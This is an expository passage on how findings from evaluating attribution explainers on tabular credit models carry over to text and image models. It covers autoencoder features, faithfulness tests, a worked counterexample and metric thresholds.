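SHAP is computed the same way for the 116 features as for the columns of a table. But the columns in a loan file are the model's actual inputs, so a lender that holds all of them fixed also fixes the score. The autoencoder's features only approximate the activity in one layer. Xie and Al-Moubayed had to compare each altered run with one where the autoencoder rewrote the activity without any edit, because rewriting alone can change the output. The other 32,652 features can also influence GPT-2, even if the probe ignores them.

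Feature names are also less certain in text and image models than in tabular ones. A bank's records define "credit history in months", but the name of an internal feature is someone's interpretation of the texts that activate it. An explanation can give the right number for a feature and still mislead because the name is wrong, as happened with the mislabeled categories in German Credit.

Internal features also can't be corrected the way entries in a record can. A credit bureau can fix an applicant's credit utilization and leave the other entries alone. A writer who wants to change one internal feature has to change the words, which usually changes many features at once. Steering can change one feature alone, but it may create a combination of features that no sentence would produce. Changing one entry in a table can cause the same problem, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.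 A tester can write a validity rule to exclude that record, but has no obvious way to write one for internal features.

### Which conclusions travel

Counterexamples and theorems carry over best, because they are about functions and don't depend on what the inputs mean. In *DeepFaith*, for example, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten faithfulness tests in one notation, in which the parts of an input can be image patches, words or columns. They then prove that one explanation would be the best on all ten tests if some explanation gives the best possible correlation for every choice of parts to remove.

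The four-factor loan shows that such an explanation may not exist. Resetting history lowers the log-odds by 4 and resetting the delinquency lowers them by 3, so history must get a larger number than the delinquency. Resetting utilization lowers them by 4 and resetting the inquiries lowers them by 2.5, so utilization must get a larger number than the inquiries. History and utilization must then have a larger total than the delinquency and the inquiries. But resetting history and utilization together lowers the log-odds by only 4, while resetting the delinquency and the inquiries together lowers them by 5.5, so the delinquency and the inquiries must have the larger total. No list of numbers satisfies all three comparisons. The same argument applies if the four factors are words in a review.

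Sarpong and Commey point out that a proven property of an explainer holds on every benchmark. The impossibility theorem for attributions even fits image and text networks better than boosted trees, which its formal conditions exclude. But a counterexample can't show how often the problem occurs. Two words in a review may interact far more or far less often than two columns in a loan file, and only measurements on the model in question can settle that.

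The steps of a test can carry over to text and image models. Removing features, planting a rule and comparing the result with a random explanation have each worked on at least two kinds of data, and the shared notation in *DeepFaith* is further evidence that the steps are the same. But the same formula can test a different claim when the data changes. For a lender, a fall in the score after a reset means that the applicant looks riskier than someone who was approved. For a photograph with a gray square in it, the fall may mean only that the model's training data had no gray squares. For each kind of data, the tester has to choose the parts, the replacement values and the random baseline again, and then state what the result would show.

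Rankings of explainers transfer poorly between kinds of data. LIME came near the bottom on photographs and near the top on point clouds, and even among synthetic tables it fell from near first to last when Katakam changed the rule. There is some evidence that rankings are fairly stable across datasets within each kind of data, but it comes from images and is disputed. A good result on one credit dataset can therefore help a lender choose which explainers to try first on the next, but it doesn't replace a test on the lender's own model.

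Numerical thresholds from tabular models hardly carry over to text and image models. The complexity metric can't exceed 1.4 for a table with four columns, but it can reach 10.8 for a photograph with 50,176 pixels, so a score of 3 is impossible for the table and indicates a very concentrated explanation for the photograph. Random explanations score about 0.6 on one of the image tests above and 0.08 on another. Reporting where each explanation's score falls between the random average and the best possible score, as a lender can do for its notices, would make results from different settings easier to compare. But a photograph divided into 196 patches has about 60 million possible lists of four patches, too many to score, so the tester would usually have to use the best list found by a search.
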